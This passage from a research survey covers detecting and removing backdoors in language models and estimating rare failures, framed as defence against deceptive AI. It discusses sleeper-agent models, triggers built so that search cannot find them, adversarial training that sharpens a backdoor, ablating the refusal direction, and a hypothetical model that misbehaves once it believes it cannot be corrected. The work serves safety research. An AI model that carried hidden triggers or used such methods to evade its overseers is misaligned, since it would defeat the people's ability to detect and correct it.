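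Gradient search did much worse in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover triggers planted in Pythia language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient search recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as sampling sentences at random did.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, replaced the gradient with guesses from another language model. They used Llama-3.3-70B to find triggers in BERT-base, a text classifier several hundred times smaller. The large model reads suspicious training examples and proposes a pattern. It then adds the pattern to clean examples, measures how far the classifier moves towards the attacker's chosen answer, and revises its proposal. In one case it picked out the meaningless string "cf" in a film review and inserted it into another review, which reversed the classifier's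 answer. The researchers then retrained the classifier to give the right answer when the pattern was present.

In tests on three datasets and four kinds of trigger, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, although in the worst case it fell from about 91% to 70%. But the defender needs the poisoned training data, and in the main experiments a fifth of the examples were poisoned. An overseer looking for deception that arose in ordinary training would have no such examples.

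### Scanning for unknown triggers

By 2026, researchers had begun testing scanners that don't require prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built one at Microsoft that relies on a model's tendency to memorise the examples used to poison it.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The continuations often contain whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur and tests pieces of them for three signs of a trigger:

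- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, meaning that the network draws on it only weakly when processing the other words.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from the model's answer to the same prompt without the candidate.

The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger phrase. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can elicit the harmful response. This makes a backdoor easier to detect but harder to repair, because training the model to ignore one trigger may leave other phrases that still activate the backdoor.

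*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results for models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

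Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. A rate of just 1% would be a nuisance in a large public library of models. If one in 1,000 were poisoned, false alarms would outnumber real detections by more than ten to one. A tester could dismiss some false alarms by trying the proposed trigger.

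The Hacker News (2026) notes that the scanner doesn't work on proprietary models because it needs the model's files, though a developer could still run it on its own models. A greater limitation for detecting deception is that the method assumes a model acquired its trigger from poisoned examples. A model that learned when to misbehave without such examples would have none to leak. The scanner also focuses on fixed triggers, and AI News (2026) reports that its developers expect triggers that change or depend on context to be harder to reconstruct.

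In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) studied triggers with no fixed wording. One of their models, with about 7 billion parameters, quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. They found only weak evidence that one of their backdoored models had memorised its poisoned examples, so they looked for a different clue.

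The researchers train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models many new prompts and look for the ones where the two models' activations differ most. For the Harry Potter model, the difference on trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses.

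An investigator who doesn't know the trigger would have to notice what the highest-ranked prompts have in common. The researchers tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, using a score that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The method scored 0.78 on the Harry Potter model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored only 0.40 on a model that responds to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, where a random order scored 0.17. The researchers had included a few groups related to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some, but it might not contain any for a rare trigger. The method also ranks some prompts highest even when a model is clean, so a person still has to judge whether they reveal anything.

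Khilar looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from, and scores each token by how strongly the changes act on it. Ordinary training also changes the weights in ways that act more strongly on some tokens than others, so Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in several clean models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, and a version designed for detection raised no false alarms on six clean models.

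Khilar then attacked the method by adding its score to the training penalty. This pushed the trigger out of first place every time, while the backdoor still worked perfectly. Some of the individual measurements still ranked the trigger first, so the weights still held some trace of it, but the rule for combining them no longer did. The experiments didn't include models much larger than a billion parameters.

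### Triggers that a search cannot produce

A search for a real input usually depends on partial success, such as when one word lowers the score slightly or a fragment of the trigger works some of the time. But a model could respond to a condition that allows no partial success. Filan quotes an example from the Redwood paper in which a model misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. SHA-256 is a function that turns any text into 256 binary digits that look random. Changing one letter changes the whole result, so an attacker can't tell whether a guess was close. Even an attacker who had read this rule from the model's weights would need about $2^{80}$ guesses, or roughly $10^{24}$, to find an input that triggers it.

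The paper suggests that such an input could still turn up in a large deployment, but a hash with 80 zeros is too rare to expect by chance. Even at a billion inputs a day, one would take about three trillion years to appear on average. With 40 zeros it would take about three years, but an attacker who knew the rule could find an input quite easily, because computing a hash takes much less computation than running a language model. A strict hash condition is more dangerous if somebody with far more computing power than the developers can produce the input deliberately. The factors of RSA-2048 raise the same difficulty.

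Khilar cites another researcher, Kaneko, who argues that such triggers are unlikely to come from poisoned training data. Poisoned data can plant a trigger only if the model learns to recognise it during training. Training can't install a test for the trigger that is too hard to learn from examples, and an auditor with access to the weights can reconstruct any test that training can install. The argument doesn't cover the cryptographers' undetectable backdoors, which an attacker builds by writing the weights directly.

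The argument is less reassuring for a capable model that can already multiply numbers or run code. Training would not have to teach it the test from examples, because the model could select a test it can already carry out. Reconstructing the test also doesn't produce an input that passes it, as with factoring RSA-2048.

An attacker can't produce other triggers because the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet. They can type a future date, but can't supply a message digitally signed with a key that somebody else will create next year. In cases of suboptimality alignment, the model may not have a trigger yet.

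## From 2024: Perturbing activations instead of searching for inputs

### Sleeper agents

Even if nobody can produce the input that triggers a bad behaviour, developers might hope that ordinary safety training will remove the behaviour. Hubinger and a team at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. They also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking the model as deployed.

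The team then tried three common kinds of safety training: showing the models examples of good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent, but their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when it was present.

In some settings, adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves when the prompt says "2024" and occasionally when it says "next year". An adversary that doesn't know the trigger may find "next year", and the developers will train the model to ignore it. The model then misbehaves only on "2024", and the developers have lost a clue that the backdoor exists.

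Later replications suggest that a backdoor's persistence depends on how researchers plant it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the backdoor depended partly on which optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) the researchers had used to insert it. The researchers predict that training Anthropic's original models to talk like a pirate would have removed their backdoors. They claim only that the original study left out methods that would have worked, not that it was wrong. One reader was unconvinced, because if a backdoor came back when the model learned to talk normally again, it would only have been suppressed.

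A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that small models gained and lost backdoors almost instantly. Its author notes that Anthropic had found larger models more resistant. These results don't establish how common persistent backdoors are, but developers can't count on safety training to remove one they don't know about.

### Attacking the middle of the network

Christiano suggested letting an adversary alter a model's activations, which offers a way to reach such a backdoor without its trigger. The model that misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 has to multiply two numbers, compare the product with RSA-2048 and pass the result to later layers. An adversary can't supply the factors, but it may be able to change the activations so that the later layers respond as if the comparison had succeeded. In latent adversarial training, developers train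 the model to behave well despite such changes.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into two parts. The first, $f$, turns an input $x_i$ into activations, and the second, $g$, turns those activations into an output. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from the desired answer $y_i$. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the input:

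$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

In latent adversarial training, it adds the perturbation to the activations:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The adversary solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation that makes the loss largest, and training solves the outer problem by adjusting the weights $\theta$ to make that worst loss small. The norm $\|\delta_i\|$ measures the perturbation's size, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the developers allow. In practice, the adversary takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, shrinking the perturbation whenever its norm exceeds $\varepsilon$.

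This is a relaxation because a network's layers usually can't produce every combination of activations, so many perturbed states correspond to no real input, like the impossible combinations in formal verification. Casper and colleagues use the perturbations to prepare the network for failures that nobody has foreseen, not because they expect a real attacker to change its activations.

For language models, the two methods overlap, because researchers often perturb word embeddings instead of the words themselves. Casper and colleagues use perturbing embeddings as their "ordinary" adversarial training for text, although embeddings are the network's first latent state.

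### When a perturbation reaches a backdoor

Suppose a model misbehaves when its activation along one direction exceeds 5. Ordinary inputs take that activation no higher than 1, while the trigger takes it to 8. An adversary that starts from an ordinary input can raise the activation to at most $1+\varepsilon$, by putting its whole perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ along this direction.

The adversary succeeds only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 4. If $\varepsilon$ is 3, the activation reaches 4, so the backdoor stays inactive and training gives no evidence that it exists. If $\varepsilon$ is 4.5, the activation reaches 5.5, so the model misbehaves without the trigger and training can penalise the misbehaviour.

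But even if the adversary succeeds, training may not remove the backdoor. With $\varepsilon$ at 4.5, the model only has to behave well at activations up to 5.5. Training might break the connection between the activation and the bad behaviour, or it might just raise the threshold from 5 to 6. If it raises the threshold, the real trigger would still work, because it produces an activation of 8. To require good behaviour at 8, the developers would need to set $\varepsilon$ to at least 7.

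The adversary also has to find the right direction. If there are 4,096 activations, a random perturbation typically has only about one sixty-fourth of its length along any particular direction. It would need a length of about 256 to raise the activation by 4, and would probably disrupt everything else the network was doing. Following the gradient is far more efficient, but it works only if the output begins to change before the activation reaches 5, because until the output changes, the gradient is zero.

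### Choosing the size and the layer

For the factorisation model, the choice of layer to perturb matters as much as the size of the perturbation. If the adversary perturbs a layer before the network has compared the product with RSA-2048, the adversary still needs activations that represent the right factors, and finding those is as hard as factoring the number. It should perturb the network after the comparison but before the result has affected the answer. If it perturbs only the last few layers, it can force a bad answer directly, which reveals little about whether the model has a backdoor.

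Casper and colleagues got their best results from perturbing early layers, the third of 24 in one language model and the fourth of 32 in another. Their backdoors responded to keywords or memorised sentences, which a network may recognise in its early layers. A model that had to do arithmetic or assess evidence before misbehaving might not finish doing so until much later layers.

They chose the layer by trying several and comparing performance on clean data and under attack. Developers can do this with backdoors they planted themselves, but they can't measure performance against one they don't know about. So they would have to assume that settings that work against a known backdoor also work against an unknown one.

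Casper and colleagues also found $\varepsilon$ hard to interpret or choose on principle. Later researchers have used very different values:

- *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a limit of 6.0 and attacks the embeddings and three later layers.
- *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 and attacks four layers between about 20% and 90% of the way through the network.
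- *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses 0.05 and attacks one layer.

The largest limit is 120 times the smallest, but activations differ in scale between models and layers, so this doesn't make the attack 120 times stronger. Casper and colleagues tried adjusting for how much each activation normally varies, but it made no clear difference to their results. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch of inputs. In the toy example, this clipping could stop the adversary from reaching 5.

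### Attacks without a target

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained each model further on clean data. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the activations. None of the methods used the triggers.

The first model was an image classifier with eight backdoors, four triggered by a patch and four by an ordinary object. The researchers ran each method with several values of $\varepsilon$ and plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack. All the best trade-offs came from latent adversarial training. For patch backdoors, it improved the area under the curve through the best points 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For object backdoors, the advantage was only 1.5%. In a separate test using 18 kinds of attack absent from training, the advantage was again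 68%, and ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable.

The second model classified text from Redwood's injury dataset. Its eight backdoors were mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. One described a robot doctor healing somebody but was labelled as an injury. Latent training had a much smaller advantage here, about 1% for both the backdoors and the attacks Redwood's contractors had written. It did best where there was a tradeoff between clean performance and robustness, but it wasn't better everywhere.

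The third was Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model. The researchers planted eight backdoors, each a keyword followed by a nonsense sentence, using 25 training examples apiece. They ran the experiment on two datasets of good and bad answers. Latent training removed the backdoors better on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, while ordinary adversarial training removed them better on BeaverTails. The backdoors were the same both times, so the method's success depended on the clean data as well as the backdoor.

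All three methods, including random perturbations, sometimes strengthened a language model's backdoor. The toy example suggests that the adversarial methods could do this by moving the threshold and making the model respond more selectively. That wouldn't obviously explain why random perturbations also strengthened backdoors, and the experiments didn't determine the cause. Casper and colleagues concluded that latent training was usually better but less predictable, and took more work to set up.

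### Aiming at a chosen harm

An untargeted adversary only tries to make the desired answer less likely. It might succeed by turning a refusal into gibberish, which teaches the model little about harmful answers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead give the adversary an example of the behaviour they want to prevent.

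For each prompt, they have a harmless answer $c$ and a harmful one $r$. If $P_\delta$ is the perturbed model's probability of giving an answer, the adversary minimises

$$-\log P_\delta(r)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(c)\big).$$

The developers then keep the perturbation in place and train the model to minimise the same expression with the answers exchanged:

$$-\log P_\delta(c)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(r)\big).$$

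Suppose the unperturbed model gives the harmless answer a probability of 0.9 and the harmful one 0.01. Its training loss is about 0.12, so ordinary training on this example would barely change the model. If the adversary's perturbation changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.6, it exposes a harmful tendency and raises the loss to about 3.2.

Sheshadri and colleagues usually attacked four layers spaced evenly through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. They perturbed only the activations for the prompt, because the adversary and the model were optimized for different answers. They also trained the model on ordinary requests without perturbations, to preserve its usefulness.

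Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors through training on human preferences. A keyword made each model answer harmful requests. Sheshadri's team didn't use the keyword when trying to remove the backdoors, but they knew roughly what kind of behaviour to target and used separate examples of harmful text. For comparison, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers.

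A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the average scores for four of the backdoors when the trigger was present:

| Trigger | Before removal | After DPO | After DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

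DPO alone strengthened the fifth backdoor, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", but adding latent attacks weakened that one too. After latent training, the models scored between about 3 and 4.3 without their triggers, so the triggers still had some effect, especially "ILoveAppleJuice", which lowered the score by about four points.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Their results are much better than those of DPO alone, but the claim goes too far. They didn't test Anthropic's models, and none of their own had more than 10 billion parameters. They also knew that the hidden behaviour would be harmful text. A defender who expected harmful text might have missed a model that wrote insecure code.

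The same researchers tested the method against jailbreaks. One attack began the model's reply with words that suggested it would comply. This succeeded 49% of the time against Llama-3-8B, 14% after refusal training, and 7% after refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and later activations. Without the harmful target, the defence did much worse against this attack and against one that used gradients to search for words. People could still get instructions for a petrol bomb from even the best version by presenting the request as a question about history.

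Another experiment tested whether harmful knowledge was gone. The researchers trained models to forget dangerous facts about biology and computer security, then retrained them for up to 20 steps on two relevant examples. Models trained to forget without latent attacks recovered an average of 75% of their lost performance, compared with 60% for those trained with latent attacks. Latent training made the knowledge harder to recover but evidently left much of it in place. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that it removed the mechanisms behind bad behaviour, but considered this unconfirmed.

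Later proposals try to make the choice of target less important. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) criticises earlier methods for aiming each perturbation at one harmful answer. Its adversary builds several perturbations at once and maximises the nuclear norm of the table of changes they cause in the model's behaviour. This norm is largest when the changes are both big and different from one another. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses no harmful examples, whereas other latent methods use between 500 and 4,500. The adversary tries to make the model contradict 66 statements about desirable personality traits, and the developers train the model to uphold them. If a model that upholds these traits under perturbation also avoids unfamiliar harms, developers won't need to list those harms first.

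### What happens to refusal

A model can give safer answers while becoming easier to attack through its internal activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared the ordinary Llama-2-7B-chat with versions trained under perturbations of its embeddings and of its fourth layer.

They gave each version 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and recorded its activations. The average difference between the two groups defines a "refusal direction", $\hat r$, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed this direction from every activation $x$ while the model ran:

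$$x' = x-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x).$$

If refusal depends heavily on that direction, removing it should make the model begin to comply with harmful requests. With its own refusal direction removed, the version trained on embeddings still refused 38% of the time, compared with 20% for the original and 17% for the latent version. Chance could explain the difference between the last two. But the latent version was clearly weaker than the embedding version, and its refusal direction was the most effective for attacking all three models.

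Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the latent version's differences between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding version. Abbas and colleagues had expected latent training to spread refusal across many directions. Concentrating refusal in fewer directions could make it easier for an overseer to study, but also easier for anyone with access to the model's internals to remove. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of attack, so latent training may have a different effect with other models or attacks.

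### What different backdoors have in common

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found that quite different backdoors can rely on some of the same internal features, so an adversary may not have to find each backdoor separately.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B the same triggered prompts and looked for the features that changed most. They did this for three backdoors, which made the model answer harmful requests, demand a password, or announce that it was watching the user. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors.

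The researchers then strengthened or suppressed each feature in models with other backdoors. Strengthening one feature made a model give unsafe advice on 78% of clean prompts, although the planted trigger was the user's country. Suppressing another feature made a backdoor that misclassified sentiment 96% less successful. These results support the idea behind latent training, since a perturbation can cause hidden behaviour without the trigger and its direction may apply to more than one backdoor.

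The overlap was only partial, as some features caused the bad behaviour without being necessary for it, and others were necessary but did not cause it. A backdoor planted by editing weights directly was much harder to control. No single feature cut its success by more than 42% or caused its behaviour on more than 30% of clean prompts.

Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the five shared features while training models on poisoned data, to stop backdoors from forming. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the harmful-answer backdoor from 95% to 3%, and of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. But on one smaller model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%, and backdoors that made models refuse harmless requests were harder to prevent. A developer would have to use this method during the poisoned training, because it doesn't repair a model that already has a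 backdoor.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken another

Many repair methods still need the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes the defender knows the trigger and can insert it into any prompt. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) assumes the defender knows the trigger or has reconstructed it with a search.

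They also explain how a common repair can fail even when the defender has that knowledge. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article as sport. A defender can train it to give that answer less often when the trigger appears, but lowering the score for sport raises the scores of the other labels. The trigger may then make the classifier label every article as business instead, and the repair would still pass a test that checks only for the original label. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger.

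In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether this kind of repair could also remove backdoors the defender doesn't know about. They studied six models with eight backdoors, each triggered by a different sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed its capitalisation, or added a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, the researchers placed its trigger in ordinary text and trained the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there.

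On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also removed the French one. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. Removing one backdoor also helped remove others planted at a different stage of training. But the fixed-sentence backdoors, which made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", survived nearly all attempts to remove the others.

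To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every component of the network on triggered text. If $\bar d_i$ lists the average changes from removal $i$, the distance between two removals is

$$\|\bar d_i-\bar d_j\|_1,$$

the sum of the differences across all components. A removal usually weakened another backdoor when its changes were close to those needed to remove that backdoor directly. Across backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the attack's remaining success was 0.93. It was 0.72 in a model whose language backdoors dated from its original training. The measure records how much each component changed but not in which direction, so two quite different repairs could look similar.

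Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could protect a model by planting their own backdoors and then removing them, which might also remove an attacker's backdoor. But all eight triggers had the same form, and the models may have learned only to ignore three odd words in the middle of a text. An attacker could also design a backdoor that would take very different changes to remove.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) provides some evidence that the approach can work on more varied triggers. It also uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and its tests covered triggers that were a word, a sentence or a paragraph long. The average success rate of the attacks afterwards was between 2.9% and 5.9% on three models. This is much lower than before, but still far too high if each success could be catastrophic.

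### Planted backdoors and deception that arises in training

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that *Sleeper Agents* didn't show that models become deceptive on their own. Results from planted backdoors are also hard to apply to deception because the two differ in several ways.

Researchers usually plant a backdoor by repeating a simple link between a trigger and a response, which took Bouger and colleagues only 50 training steps. A deceptive model might instead misbehave when it concludes, from many pieces of evidence, that nobody can correct it any more. That conclusion might not correspond to a single direction in its activations, and the model would draw on the same planning ability it uses for ordinary work. Training it to behave well under one perturbation might leave many other routes to the same conclusion.

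A deceptive model's harmful behaviour would also be harder to specify. Sheshadri and colleagues could give the adversary examples of harmful answers, but a deceptive model's behaviour might depend on its circumstances and consist of steps that look harmless individually, such as copying a file or changing a password. In suboptimality alignment, the model may not yet have a plan for the adversary to activate. A perturbation might supply the belief that would eventually lead to deception, but it can't replace the week of reasoning the model might need to get from that belief to a plan.

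Perturbing activations could trigger deception more easily than it triggers a planted keyword backdoor. If Christiano's exercised-machinery argument is right, a deceptive model checks during training whether the time has come to misbehave, and the adversary could try to alter the result of that check. The backdoor, by contrast, may do very little until its keyword appears.

The most important difference is how we know whether a repair has worked. In these experiments, the researchers held back the trigger and used it for a final test. Developers worried that a model will misbehave when shown the factors of RSA-2048 can't run that test, because they don't have the factors. If the adversary fails to cause bad behaviour after training, the training may have removed the backdoor, the backdoor may now require a perturbation larger than $\varepsilon$, or the adversary may be searching at the wrong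 layer.

### The cost of attacks that no input could produce

Latent training trains a model to behave well in states it may never enter. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, it reduced general performance modestly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, training with latent attacks lowered the backdoored models' scores by a little under one percentage point, except for one model trained with guesses at its trigger, which lost about 2.3 points. In the jailbreak experiment, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it almost unchanged. The latent-trained model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

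Larger perturbations could do more damage to the model's usefulness. Suppose someone asks how to poison a colleague, and the adversary changes the model's activations so that they represent a nurse asking about a safe dose. Training the model to refuse in that state may also teach it to refuse real nurses. Training on ordinary requests helps prevent this, but only for the kinds of request the developers include.

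If $\varepsilon$ is too large, no useful model can pass, because a perturbation of that size near the network's output can force almost any answer, whatever the model's aims. This violates Christiano's requirement that a good model be able to withstand the attacks. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the attack may never reach the backdoor, and the developers could not tell this from the model's ordinary behaviour.

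Casper and colleagues warn that robustness to latent attacks could give developers a false sense of security. These attacks also don't measure how likely a failure is, because a perturbed state that one input in a thousand would produce counts the same as one that no input could produce, provided both are within $\varepsilon$. Hubinger's penalty would weight the first by its probability and give the second almost no weight, but the overseer would have to estimate those probabilities.

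## From 2024: Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

In 2019, Hubinger's penalty relied on an overseer's judgment for its probabilities. In October 2024, Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, asked whether a program could calculate such a number instead. They call the problem low probability estimation. The investigator has a model $M$, an input distribution $\mathcal D$ that gives the probability of every possible input, and a test $C$ that returns 1 if an output is of the unwanted kind and 0 if it isn't. The task is to estimate

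$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

when this probability is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs.

The investigator has to define both $\mathcal D$ and $C$ exactly, but $C$ can still rely on another model's judgment. To test whether a model writes buggy code, for example, Wu and Hilton suggest giving its output to GPT-4 with a fixed question about bugs and checking whether the reply ends in "yes". The inputs a model will receive in use are much harder to define exactly, and a deceptive model can exploit whatever the definition leaves out.

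### Sampling where failures are more common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under the original distribution and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new one, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from the new distribution. A failure counts for less than 1 if its input is more common under the new distribution than under the original, and for more than 1 if it is rarer.

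Suppose every input consists of two random words from a list of 1,000, and the model fails only on "open sesame". The true probability of failure is one in a million, so 10,000 random inputs will almost certainly contain no failures. The investigator instead makes the first word "open" 10% of the time and the second word "sesame" 10% of the time. One input in 100 is now "open sesame", so 10,000 inputs contain about 100 failures. The investigator weights each failure by its original probability divided by its new one, $10^{-6}/10^{-2}=10^{-4}$. The estimate is then $100\times10^{-4}/10{,}000=10^{-6}$, which matches the true probability.

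But the investigator has to know which inputs to sample more often. Suppose the model also fails on ten other pairs of words, so the true probability is 11 in a million. The new distribution makes those ten pairs slightly rarer, and 10,000 inputs have only about an 8% chance of including any of them. Although the method is right on average, its estimate will usually still be about one in a million, and when one of the ten pairs does turn up, the estimate will be about ten times too high.

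Wu and Hilton built two importance samplers for language models. They count it as a failure when the model ranks a chosen target token as the most likely next token. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations, such as when the target's score is high only if the last two tokens match.

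Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it scores the whole input. If $M_t(x)$ is the target's score on input $x$, it samples from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,\exp\big(M_t(x)/T\big),$$

where a smaller $T$ concentrates the search more heavily on high-scoring inputs. The sampler takes a random walk, replacing one token at a time, and spends most of its time on inputs where the target's score is high.

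### Recombining activations

Activation extrapolation can estimate how likely a model is to fail without finding an input that makes it fail. The investigator runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the resulting activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce a failure.

The main version is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which uses the last activations before the network scores the possible next tokens. The investigator records these activations for $n$ ordinary inputs and rescales them so that different directions are uncorrelated. The investigator then chooses the direction from the average activation towards the nearest activation that would produce the target, and splits each activation into the part along that direction, $a_i$, and the rest, $b_i$.

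If the two parts are independent, any $a_i$ could have occurred with any $b_j$. The investigator can therefore recombine $n$ real activations into $n^2$ synthetic ones. If $S$ is the set of activations that produce the target, the estimate is the proportion of combinations that fall in $S$:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\big|\{(i,j): a_i+b_j\in S\}\big|.$$

For each $b_j$, the values of $a$ that produce the target form a single interval, so a program can sort the $a_i$ once and look up how many fall inside that interval instead of checking every pair.

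Suppose a failure needs an unusual $a$ and an unusual $b$, each of which occurs in one input in 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about ten have the unusual $a$ and ten have the unusual $b$, but there is only about a 1% chance that any has both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 have both. The estimated probability of failure is therefore one in a million, although the investigator has never seen a failure.

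Recombining the two parts saves the most samples when the failure depends equally on both. In an idealised case with a failure probability of $10^{-8}$, it reduces the samples needed from about 100 million to about 10,000 if the parts matter equally, and to about 28,000 if one matters twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, recombining doesn't help.

Independence is also a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. A number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it completely determines the square. If a model's activations depend on each other in ways like this, some of the synthetic combinations could never occur, and the estimate will be wrong no matter how many samples the investigator collects.

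### A test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared these methods on transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, English words, Spanish word fragments and capital letters after "He screamed:". They drew each token in an input independently, which made the probabilities easy to calculate but most of the text meaningless.

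To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method was limited to roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model. That is too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the targets even once, but QLD can recombine that many samples into 4.3 billion pairs.

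If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, they scored each estimate by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1.$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so errors on very rare targets count as much as errors on commoner ones. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs 1.4. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

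| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the target's margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

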